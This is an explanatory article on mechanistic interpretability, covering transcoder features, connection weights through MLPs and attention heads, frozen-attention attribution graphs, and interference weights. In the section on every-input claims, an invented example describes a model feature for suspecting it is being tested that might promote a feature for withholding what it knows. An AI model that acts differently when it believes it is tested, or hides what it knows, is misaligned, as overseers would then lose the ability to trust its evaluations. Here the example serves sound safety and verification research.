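# Input-dependent attention and circuit claims read from a transformer's weights

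## How transcoders and attention heads pass information between features

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Most of this work studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and much of it describes behaviour in terms of circuits. A circuit is a part of the model's computation that accounts for a particular behaviour, drawn as components with arrows between them. Researchers can trace a circuit on one prompt by running the model and recording which components influenced which others. They can also try to read it from the weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input. A connection read from the weights is attractive because it might hold for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Attention, the mechanism that moves information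 from one word to another, makes this difficult because the model recomputes for each text how much information to move and from where.

### The residual stream and the MLP layers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 numbers. The embedding is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer contains an attention module and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each of these takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier components.

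*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this sum. It treats the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Because the stream is linear, multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a much later layer gives "virtual weights", which measure how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer reads.

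That works only up to the next nonlinear step, and every MLP contains one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard form as

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the stream at one position and σ is a nonlinear function that acts separately on each of the intermediate numbers, the neurons. One cannot simply multiply W₂ by W₁, since σ stands between them. The neurons are also awkward units to reason about, because a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

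The usual remedy is to look for features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, found by a sparse dictionary method, that is active on few inputs and often has a describable meaning. The best-known of these methods, the sparse autoencoder, approximates the activations at one point in the model as a sum of a few feature vectors from a large dictionary. Features are better units of analysis, but finding them this way doesn't simplify the MLP's computation. A feature before an MLP still affects a feature after it through a great many neurons, and how each neuron responds to a small change depends on what else is in the residual stream at the time.

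Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the problem with surnames. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames, located before an MLP, helps to activate a feature after it. We cannot tell from that experiment whether a feature for English surnames would activate the later feature on other inputs, or whether the later feature stays at zero on some inputs where the Polish feature is active. Averaging over many inputs gives a general picture but hides what mattered on any one of them. The researchers wanted to describe both the general behavior and what mattered on a particular input, and to keep the two separate.

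### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network that learns to imitate an MLP layer. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues it has one hidden layer. For an MLP input x it computes

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a row of W_enc, and a decoder vector, which is a column of W_dec. To compute a feature's activation, the transcoder takes the dot product of the encoder vector with x, adds the feature's bias, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It then multiplies each decoder vector by its feature's activation and adds up the results, plus a constant, to approximate the MLP's output.

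Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term measures the distance between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output. The second penalises activation, so that most features are zero on any given token, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term. A sparse autoencoder uses the same equations but is trained to reproduce its own input. Because a transcoder is trained to reproduce what the MLP does to that input, its weights can reveal something about the computation as well as the representation.

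Dunefsky and colleagues gave each transcoder 32 times as many features as the model has dimensions, or 24,576 per layer for GPT-2 small. One of their transcoders, for a 410-million-parameter model, had about 44 features active on an average token. They rated 50 random features from this transcoder and 50 from a comparable sparse autoencoder without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's interpretable. Dictionaries have since grown, and the Qwen-3 transcoders used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

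### The fixed number between two features

The main result now takes only a few lines. Let i be a feature in one layer's transcoder and i′ a feature in a later layer's, both at token position t. Write d for a decoder vector, e for an encoder vector and z for an activation. The activation of i′ is

ReLU(e_i′ · x + b_i′)

where x is the residual stream just before the later MLP. Assume that i′ is active, so that the ReLU changes nothing, and set the constant bias aside. What is left is the dot product e_i′ · x. Since x is a sum over the embedding and all earlier components, the dot product splits into a sum as well, with one term for each. One of those terms is e_i′ · MLP(…) for the layer in which i lives. If the transcoder is a good enough imitation, it can stand in for that MLP, and its output is again a sum, this time over features. The share that belongs to feature i is

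contribution of i to i′ at position t = z_i(t) × (d_i · e_i′)

An earlier feature i changes the input of a later feature i′ by its activation times a connection weight. The activation depends on the text, but the connection weight is a dot product of two vectors that are fixed after training. For example, if the connection weight is 0.5, then i raises the input of i′ by 2 in any text where i has activation 4.

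This lets a researcher answer the surname question directly from the weights. To label a first-layer feature, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied its encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, an operation they call de-embedding. For one feature, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish surnames. In a separate case study of an unlabelled feature in a middle layer of GPT-2 small, they ranked the first-layer features by their connection weight to it. The top two were a feature for Eastern European surname endings and one for English surnames such as Burnett and Hawkins. They concluded that the unlabelled feature responds to surnames in general, which a prompt containing one Polish name would not have shown.

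The formula covers only the direct path. Feature i can also affect i′ through features in the layers between them. Each indirect path multiplies two or more connection weights and has an effect only when the intermediate features are active.

### Whether the later feature fires

The connection weight describes how the earlier feature affects the later feature's input. It does not show whether the later feature fires, since the derivation starts by assuming that i′ is active.

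In the invented example, if i′ has a bias of −3, a contribution of 2 from i brings its input to −1, and the ReLU returns zero. If another feature adds 2, i′ fires with activation 1. If a third feature then subtracts 2, the activation returns to zero. The connection weight from i is 0.5 throughout. However large that weight is, it doesn't determine by itself whether the Polish feature can be active while the later one stays off, which was the second surname question. That also depends on the threshold of i′ and on everything else that contributes to its input on the given text.

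Some newer transcoders use a more complicated threshold. In a JumpReLU transcoder, a feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold learned in training. A TopK transcoder keeps only the k largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can receive a large input and still end at zero if k unrelated features receive larger ones. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), which traces circuits in image models, uses TopK transcoders.

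Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before every attention module and MLP, adds a further dependence on the input. Elhage and colleagues show that most of this operation is a fixed linear map that can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the division by the vector's standard deviation remains, and that divisor varies with position and text. Dunefsky and colleagues estimate the scaling factor on the given input and multiply it in. All contributions to i′ at one position share this factor, so it preserves their relative sizes but changes their absolute size, which determines whether they overcome the bias.

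Transcoders also imitate MLPs imperfectly. Dunefsky and colleagues report a feature in GPT-2 small that responds to "caught" as a participle. In the original model, it reached 19.97 on "He was caught" and only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of all the preceding MLPs, the two values were 16.45 and 9.00. Most of the grammatical distinction was lost, and connection weights between those transcoders' features could not recover it.

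In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting point, then counted the features with a close match in the other run. With about 32,000 features per transcoder, about 9,800 had a match, and 7,600 of those were near-copies of single MLP neurons. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match. They also compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix of its responses to small changes in input, with that of the real MLP. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, where 1 is perfect alignment, and the features that did not resemble a neuron scored about 0.05 on their own. They did not test agreement under larger interventions, and they are unsure what the unstable features represent. Still, a connection weight between two unstable features is rather weak evidence about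 the MLP, even though it is exact for the transcoder it was read from.

### One attention head, step by step

An MLP works on each position separately, so only attention carries information between positions. An attention module consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. In each head, a destination position t can receive information from any source position s up to and including t.

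1. The head multiplies the stream at t by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and the stream at each source position by W_K to get a key. Both are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. The result is the attention score for the pair (t, s).
3. It applies the softmax: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. This yields the attention pattern A(t,s), a set of non-negative weights that sum to one.
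4. It multiplies the stream at each source position by W_V to get a value, and averages the values using the weights A(t,s).
5. It multiplies the average by W_O, which brings it back to the full width of the stream, and adds it at position t.

Most of the later difficulties come from the softmax, which makes each attention weight depend on every position the head can see. Suppose three source positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth position with a score of 4 lowers the first weight to about 0.11, even though the query and the first three keys are unchanged.

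Elhage and colleagues observed that the four matrices act only in pairs. Leaving aside the constant divisor, the score is x_tᵀ W_QK x_s, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. The output at t is the sum over s of A(t,s) W_OV x_s, where W_OV = W_O W_V. W_QK is called the QK circuit and determines where the head attends, while W_OV is called the OV circuit and determines what the head copies from an attended position and how it writes it. All the nonlinearity is in the attention pattern, so once the pattern is given, the head's output is a linear function of the stream.

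Elhage and colleagues point out that if a single head in a one-layer model makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because the destination word ("in" or "at") affects how strongly the head attends to "keep" but not what the head copies from there.

### A connection through a head

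The argument for the direct path carries over. The output of a head is one more term in the residual stream, so its contribution to a later feature i′ is the dot product of e_i′ with that output. Dunefsky and colleagues write the part that comes from source position s as

A(t,s) × ((W_OVᵀ e_i′) · x_s)

The vector W_OVᵀ e_i′ is the later feature's encoder carried backwards through the OV circuit. It measures how much of what lies in the stream at s would push i′ if the head attended there. The stream at s is itself a sum, and an earlier transcoder feature i supplies one term of it, z_i(s) d_i. Putting that term in place of x_s gives the contribution of a single source feature:

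z_i(s) × A(t,s) × (e_i′ · W_OV d_i)

The last factor is again a fixed number, computed from the head's weights and the transcoders' weights. The activation z_i(s) changes with the text, as it did on the direct path. The new factor, the attention weight A(t,s), also changes with the text, for reasons that may be unrelated to either feature. If the activation is again 4 and the fixed factor 0.5, the push on i′ is about 1.3 with the attention weight of 0.67 from the softmax example, and about 0.2 after the fourth token joins. Layer normalisation now enters twice, once at s before the head and once at t before the later MLP.

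Dunefsky and colleagues call the factor A(t,s) a "score", whereas Elhage and colleagues use that word for the value before the softmax. In both papers, the post-softmax weight multiplies the OV output.

The fixed factor can be informative without any prompt. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a year later than 37, and earlier work had traced this behaviour to the MLP in layer 10. Dunefsky and colleagues picked out the layer-10 features that varied most over a hundred such prompts. They then computed e_i′ · W_OV d_i between first-layer features and these layer-10 features, using one layer-9 head that they had found to matter on the prompts. The strongest connections came from features whose top tokens included two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The head's weights therefore allow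 it to carry information about a year to the layer-10 features. The QK circuit determines whether the head attends to the year in a given sentence.

The three-factor formula does not show that feature i can also affect the attention pattern. The key at s is computed from the stream at s, which includes feature i, so a change in z_i(s) can also change A(t,s). Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that earlier components can have very nonlinear effects in this way. They follow the existing practice of treating the pattern as fixed and leave the computation of attention patterns to future work. Others have since approached this problem through QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Holding the pattern fixed remains common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image-generating transformer, calls the connection between two features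 input-invariant on paths through MLPs alone. It freezes attention for each prompt, so its attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another, are specific to that prompt.

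## What an every-input claim says, and what the weights alone settle

Some connection weights are the same for every text, so it is tempting to make statements about them with "always" or "never" in them, and arguments about safety often need such statements. Take an invented example. An earlier feature is active when the text suggests that someone is testing the model. A later feature is active when the model is about to withhold something it knows. A developer would like to say that the test feature never promotes the withholding feature. This could mean any of four things:

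1. On one particular prompt, the test feature did not push the withholding feature up.
2. On average over a dataset, for instance ten thousand logged conversations, the push was zero or negative.
3. No input in a bounded set, for instance all texts of 20 tokens, produces a positive push.
4. No input that the model can accept produces a positive push.

An attribution graph can support the first statement. For example, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces the computation of an 18-layer language model on individual prompts. A positive push on a single prompt also refutes the fourth statement, and it refutes the third if the prompt belongs to the set. A prompt without a positive push leaves both statements open.

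An average can hide the case the developer is worried about. Suppose the push is −1 in 9,999 conversations and +50 in the last one. The average is still about −1, so the second statement is true even though the test feature strongly promotes withholding in one conversation.

One can check a claim about a bounded set of inputs by running the model on all of them if the set is small enough. The war prompts that Dunefsky and colleagues used cover every two-digit ending of the first year, so there are 100 of them. A claim that holds on all 100 is an every-input claim about that set, although those prompts are only a small sample of the sentences that contain years. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, so a claim about all of those needs a proof, as does the fourth statement. One way to prove such a claim is to prove it for a larger but simpler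 set of cases that is certain to include every real input.

### Bounds from the OV weights

The simplest proof of this kind ignores where the heads attend. An earlier feature i at position s contributes to a later feature i′ at position t, through one head, the product z_i(s) × A(t,s) × (e_i′ · W_OV d_i). Call the last factor the head's OV weight for this pair of features, and write w_h for the OV weight of head h. The heads of a layer all add their outputs to the residual stream, so together they contribute

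z_i(s) × [A₁(t,s) w₁ + A₂(t,s) w₂ + …]

The sum in brackets is the connection weight through the layer. Without the attention patterns we cannot compute it, but we do know that every A_h(t,s) lies between 0 and 1. The sum is smallest when the heads with negative OV weights attend only to s and the others ignore s, and largest in the opposite case. Therefore

sum of the negative w_h ≤ connection weight ≤ sum of the positive w_h

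If two heads have OV weights of +3 and −2, the connection weight lies between −2 and +3, so the OV weights alone do not determine even its sign. If the first head puts an attention weight of 0.9 on s and the second puts 0.1 there, the connection weight is 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5. If the attention weights are 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5. The attention weights belong to different heads, so they need not sum to one.

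With OV weights of +3 and +2, the bounds are 0 and 5. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative, so the direct contribution can't be negative on any text. With weights of −3 and −2, the contribution can't be positive, which is the result the developer hoped for, at least for the direct contribution through this layer.

The argument can only rule out connection weights, because it allows every combination of attention weights, including those that no text produces. Both heads read the same residual stream, so their patterns may be linked. If the first head in the mixed example always attended to s at least as much as the second, the connection weight 3A₁ − 2A₂ would be at least A₁, and so never negative. An interval that reaches above zero is therefore not evidence that the test feature ever promotes the withholding feature. Showing whether it does requires examining the QK circuits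 or finding a text on which it happens.

Feature i may also be active at many source positions at once. Because each head's attention weights over all positions sum to one, the combined contribution still lies between Z times the lower bound and Z times the upper bound, where Z is the highest activation of i anywhere in the text. For the mixed example with Z = 4, the range is −8 to 12.

Proving from the weights alone that one feature never promotes another through a layer of GPT-2 small requires the OV weights for that pair to be zero or negative in all 12 heads. If the signs were independent coin tosses, the proof would work for one pair in 4,096, or about 147,000 of the 604 million pairs between two transcoders with 24,576 features each. Signs in a trained model are not coin tosses, so the real share could be higher or lower, but a developer who starts from one particular pair should not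 count on the proof working for it.

### Why a positive contribution can go with a negative effect

Even when all the OV weights are positive, the result concerns only one term in the input of i′, so more of feature i doesn't necessarily mean more of feature i′.

One reason is that i′ may receive the same information by other routes. If there are further layers between the head and i′, features in those layers can respond to i and push i′ down by more than the direct path pushes it up. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) met a similar problem when they studied how single MLP neurons affect a model's output. In a 405-million-parameter model, they found that most neurons act through later layers that read their output, and that few change the next-token prediction directly. They also compared each neuron's direct contribution to the prediction with the effect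 of removing the neuron, because later layers can cancel that contribution.

Feature i can also change the attention pattern. Suppose two heads, with OV weights +3 and +2, each put an attention weight of 0.5 on s while i has activation 4. The contribution to i′ is 4 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2) = 10. If the activation rises to 5 and this changes the keys so that both attention weights fall to 0.3, the contribution falls to 5 × (0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 2) = 7.5, which is still positive, as the bounds guarantee. The attention lost from s goes to other positions, whose content may raise or lower i′.

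A claim about size, such as "the test feature never adds more than 1", also needs a limit on the activation. ReLU has no upper limit, but the normalisation before the MLP supplies one. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders on MLP inputs after layer normalisation. Without the learned gain and shift, a normalised vector of 768 numbers has a length of at most √768, or about 27.7, so a feature whose encoder vector has length 1 and whose bias is zero cannot exceed that. The feature would reach that limit only if the residual stream pointed exactly along the encoder vector, and perhaps no text makes it do so. The highest activation in a dataset is a more realistic limit, but other texts may exceed it.

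### Normalisation as a second input-dependent factor

Layer normalisation also affects the contribution itself. On a path through a head, it divides the residual stream by its standard deviation twice: by σ_s at the source position and by σ_t at the destination. With the rest of the operation folded into the weights, the contribution is

z_i(s) × [A₁(t,s) w₁ + A₂(t,s) w₂ + …] / (σ_s σ_t)

Both divisors are positive, so the argument about signs still holds, but the argument about sizes needs a further assumption. For example, with an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 2.5, the contribution is 1 if the divisors are 2 and 5, and 0.5 if they are 2 and 10. Contributions from different source positions also have different values of σ_s, so the text can change which is larger even when activations and attention weights stay the same.

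The divisor σ_t depends on the whole residual stream, including feature i. Suppose a later feature would receive a total of 12 without the division, with 2 of that coming from i, and σ_t is 4. The later feature receives 3. If i doubles, the total before division rises to 14, and suppose the larger vector raises σ_t to 5. The later feature now receives 2.8, less than before, even though the part from i has grown from 0.5 to 0.8. To capture this kind of change, Oh and colleagues include the full derivative of the normalisation when they work out which direction a neuron responds to.

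All of these calculations describe the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and the original model may behave differently.

### Small weights and "no connection"

The two features are unconnected along the direct path on every input if the decoder vector of one is exactly perpendicular to the encoder vector of the other. Trained vectors practically never are, so a developer can almost never avoid the question of sign by saying that the features are unconnected. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036, so two unrelated features with vectors of length 1 will typically have a connection weight of a few hundredths. Some small weights may be side effects of fitting many features into few dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard such weights as a central obstacle to describing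 a model's circuits in general.

In practice, "no connection" means "a connection below some threshold", and the threshold must account for everything that multiplies the weight. With an activation of 20, about what the "caught" feature reached in GPT-2 small, a weight of 0.036 produces a push of 0.72. Small pushes also add up. The transcoder with 44 active features per token belongs to a model with 1,024 dimensions, where a typical chance weight is 0.031. If 44 features with activation 1 act on a later feature through weights of that size, their combined push is about 0.2 when the signs are random and 1.4 when the signs are all the same. A claim about every input has to allow for the same-sign case unless someone can rule it out.

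### A map of the channels that weights permit

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, applies the weights-only approach to a whole model. The map covers attention heads, MLP neurons, and the matrices through which tokens enter and leave the model. For every pair in which the first component can feed the second, Wang computes

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix with which the earlier component writes to the residual stream, R is the matrix with which the later component reads from it, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This coupling coefficient extends a score that Elhage and colleagues used for pairs of heads. It ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 when the later component reads nothing that the earlier one writes. A pair of heads has three coefficients, because the earlier head's output can enter the later head's keys, queries or values.

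To decide what counts as high, Wang compares each pair with the same two matrices randomly rotated relative to each other. For these random rotations, C² averages exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream, and Wang also derives the spread around it. The calculation needs no text. On one consumer graphics card, it took 15 seconds for the 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for the 130 billion pairs in Pythia-6.9B. The other five models were GPT-2 medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M, Pythia-160m and Pythia-2.8B.

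In each model, between 70% and 89% of the coefficients for pairs of heads were at least two standard deviations from chance, many of them below it. Among connections into another head's values in GPT-2 small, 25% were above chance and 65% below. A randomly initialised model of the same shape had about 2% on each side, so training produces both the high and the low coefficients. Wang also found 140,927 pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small with a cosine of at least 0.2 in absolute value, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

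Wang then kept only the pairs of heads that stood out from others of the same kind at the same distance in layers, which left 1,051 of 28,512 connections in GPT-2 small. A standard clustering method divided the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. When Wang fixed the output of each head in this community at its average, the model lost 94.7% of its advantage on repeated random text, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of 30 heads. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. Wang had evidently used the weights to find heads that matter for copying and that the usual behavioural test misses.

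The results for other models are less clear. In GPT-Neo-125M, random sets of heads did nearly as much damage as the community, and Wang does not count that model as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, too many to give a precise location.

A further experiment removed two directions from the residual stream, which eliminated 82% to 96% of the copying advantage in six models. For the Pythia models, however, Wang had to use activations to estimate part of what guided the choice of directions, and the removal raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.1 to 9.7 nats. A rise of 8 nats divides the probability of the correct next token by about 3,000, on a geometric average, so the removal damaged far more than these models' ability to copy.

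Wang describes the map as showing potential connectivity, not actual communication. A high coefficient means that a later component would pick up much of what an earlier one writes, but the earlier one may write nothing on a given text. For connections into values, the later component must also attend to the position where the earlier one wrote, and the coefficient doesn't account for the attention pattern.

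A low coefficient doesn't mean a channel is closed, either. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 small, Wang calculated that perfect separation would put the coefficient 36 standard deviations below chance. Among the model's below-chance connections into values, the median was 10 standard deviations below chance, though the scale differs somewhat from pair to pair.

The coefficient also ignores sign and overall size. Multiplying a writer's matrix by −1 reverses every push it produces but leaves C unchanged. Wang suggests adding transcoder features to the map in future work. For two features, C would be the absolute cosine between a decoder vector and an encoder vector, so a developer who wants to know whether one feature ever promotes the other would need the signed connection weight.

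Two results give some evidence of how often permitted channels carry anything. Wang found that strongly aligned pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small (cosine of at least 0.5) tend to be active together on ordinary text. Their median absolute correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares how closely the weights of ten heads align with the output of a core group of heads and how strongly those ten heads are coupled to the group when the model runs. Alignment of the query weights predicted the coupling, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlations for the key and value weights were about −0.25 and −0.26, and with only ten heads neither is distinguishable from zero.

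## Freezing attention patterns on one prompt and averaging over many

A transformer's weights limit what information its heads can carry. To find out what the heads carried on a given text, researchers have to run the model and record where each head attended. They can then hold those attention patterns constant and analyse that text, or repeat the measurement on many texts and average the results.

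### A linear copy of the model for one prompt

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues are built with cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. When the largest of these transcoders replaces all the MLPs in their 18-layer model, the resulting replacement model predicts the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. Errors in early layers also compound in later ones, so the replacement model is a poor guide to what the original did on any particular prompt.

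For each prompt, they therefore build a closer copy, the local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record every attention pattern and every normalisation denominator (the standard deviation by which a normalisation step divides). From then on, these count as constants.
2. They put transcoder features in place of the MLPs.
3. At each layer and position, they add the error term, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. This is also a constant.

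The copy reproduces the original's output exactly on the prompt it was built for. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

Freezing is what makes the edges of the graph linear. In the original model, information from an earlier feature i passes through normalisation on its way to a later feature i′, and it can also change the softmax that decides where the heads attend. Once the patterns and denominators are constants, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain between the decoder vector of i and the encoder vector of i′. The edge from i at position s to i′ at position t is then

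edge = z_i(s) × W(s,t)

where W is the connection weight on this prompt. The input to i′ is the sum of its incoming edges.

W adds up all the routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. At each layer, a route either stays at its position in the residual stream, which changes nothing, or moves through a head, which multiplies the vector by W_OV and by the head's attention weight. Suppose three routes matter in an invented case:

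- A head in layer 5 carries the information straight to t. Its attention weight is 0.4 and its OV weight is 2, which gives 0.8.
- A head in layer 6 also carries it straight to t, with an attention weight of 0.5 and an OV weight of −1, which gives −0.5.
- The layer-5 head carries it to a position in between (attention weight 0.5), and the layer-6 head carries it on to t (attention weight 0.2). The weight through both OV circuits is 3, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.3.

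The total is W = 0.6, so if i has activation 4, the edge is 2.4.

One backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, gives the sum over routes for all sources of a target feature at once, so in practice nobody lists the routes. The full graph also includes token embeddings, error terms and logits (the model's scores for possible next tokens), and can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it, typically to a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

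They write that a graph accounts for the information that flows between positions, "but not why the model moved that information". For example, they asked a model in which year World War II ended and offered three answers. The graph for "B" led back to a feature that is active after "(b)" on the correct answer, but it did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. They report many cases in which this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless". In one, the model completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph leaves out the match between the two "Aunts".

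Their follow-up experiments do not fill this gap. To check a graph, they change a feature's activation in the original model and measure the effect on later features, while keeping the attention patterns at their recorded values. They point out that a direct edge is then almost certain to pass, because the experiment repeats the linear calculation that produced it. The experiments do test longer chains of features. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of switching off the first.

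A frozen graph can depend heavily on the step at which it is recorded, as the image generator in *DifFRACT* shows. The generator starts from noise and refines it in four steps, using the same network each time, and the researchers record patterns and denominators separately for each prompt and step. Over 20 target features in the image half of the network, the average share of attribution that came from the text half fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. The suppression experiments replaced only the MLP that contained the feature and let the rest of the network run normally, so attention could respond to the change.

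### The effect that freezing leaves out

The omission has a simple formula. Take one head and one destination. Let v_j be the push that i′ would receive if the head attended only to position j. The head's actual push is the average of these values, weighted by the attention pattern:

o = A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + …

An earlier feature i at position s enters this sum in two ways. Each extra unit of i raises v_s by the OV weight w. It also changes the key at s, which raises the attention score there by some amount c. When the score at s rises by a small amount ε, the softmax raises A_s by A_s(1 − A_s)ε and lowers every other A_j by A_s A_j ε. The head gives up a little of its current average o in exchange for more of v_s. Per unit of i, the push on i′ therefore changes at the rate

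A_s w + A_s (v_s − o) c

A frozen analysis includes only A_s w. The other term is the effect through the pattern.

Suppose the head divides its attention equally between s and one other position, so A_s = 0.5. Feature i has activation 1 and an OV weight of 1, and nothing else contributes to the value at s, so v_s = 1. The value at the other position is 3, so the head's push is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Let c = 2. The frozen part is 0.5 × 1 = +0.5, and the part through the attention pattern is 0.5 × (1 − 2) × 2 = −1, so the total is −0.5. The attribution graph would show i promoting i′, even though a slight increase in i lowers the input to i′.

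The rate applies only to small changes. For larger ones, we can recompute the softmax:

| Change in the activation of i | Frozen prediction | Actual change in the push |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (switched off) | −0.5 | +0.64 |
| +0.1 | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| +1 | +0.5 | +0.12 |

Adding a full unit of i increases v_s enough to offset the attention that the other position lost, so the change is positive again. Even a sign that is correct for small changes may therefore be wrong for large ones on the same prompt.

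If w is positive, freezing the pattern gives the wrong sign for small changes whenever c(o − v_s) is larger than w. Anyone who relies on an edge can check this for their prompt. The effect through the pattern is zero if i does not influence the score or if v_s equals the head's average. It is also small when the head attends almost entirely to s, because o is then close to v_s. With A_s = 0.99 in the example, the frozen part is 0.99 and the part through the pattern is only −0.04.

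A feature at the destination can change the query, and with it the scores of all positions. If such a feature raised the score of the other position in the example by 2 per unit, it would raise the push on i′ at a rate of 1, but the frozen analysis would not count this effect. Ameisen and colleagues drew a graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", where the model completes the acronym NDAG. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect this is because it acts mainly on attention patterns. Other heads can also respond to a change, and some compensate for it.

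Single features do influence attention in real models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) switched off features of Gemma and Llama models that it had flagged as likely to attract attention, then measured the change in the next layer's attention from later positions to the feature's position. Depending on the setting, the median change was between about 0.0001 and 0.003, typically 9 to 37 times the effect of a comparable unflagged feature. Each measurement is an average over many later positions, typically 50 to 80, so a change of 0.05 at one of 50 positions and none at the others would count as only 0.001. The experiment does not show how often such changes reverse the sign of an edge, since that also depends on what the head reads elsewhere.

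### Global weights and the paths they omit

Ameisen and colleagues use "global weights" to describe connections beyond a single prompt. The global weight between two features covers only the direct path through the residual stream. It is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between. This extends the connection weight of an ordinary transcoder to features that write to several layers.

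A global weight leaves out paths through attention entirely. Ameisen and colleagues note that adding a fixed number for every head would help only if one knew when each head attends where, and would still leave out paths through several heads in a row. A global weight can therefore be zero even when there is a strong connection through a head.

Even large direct weights can mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a transcoder for its MLP. One transcoder feature is active on line breaks in repetitive blocks of code. Its largest positive direct connections come from the position embeddings, the vectors that encode a token's place in the text. But position information also reaches the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect. The two inputs add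 up to a roughly constant amount, so position has little net effect on the feature. The feature is instead activated by evidence of code that the attention heads bring in from earlier tokens such as "public". The heads bring similar evidence to other whitespace tokens, but negative direct connections keep the feature mostly inactive on them.

### Interference weights

Many direct weights seem to serve no purpose. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest global weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

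The likely cause is again that the model has more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors of unrelated features overlap. Olah and colleagues call the unwanted connections interference weights and discuss two ways to define them. The first compares each weight with the value it would ideally have if the features did not have to share dimensions. The second removes the weight and measures the change in the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises. If the loss stays the same or falls, the weight counts as interference.

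Small artificial networks illustrate the problem. One had to squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them. In two training runs from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not have separated them.

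In a language model, one can at least count the weights that are never used. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features of their 18-layer model and checked on about 150 million tokens whether connected features were ever active together. Even among the most positive 0.0001% of weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They consider this suggestive but not conclusive evidence of interference, because the sample may have missed the texts on which those weights matter.

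### Weighting by co-activation

One remedy is to multiply each global weight V by a measure of how often it has anything to do. The expected residual attribution, which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed for their transcoders, is

ERA = V × average of z_i, counting only tokens where i′ is active

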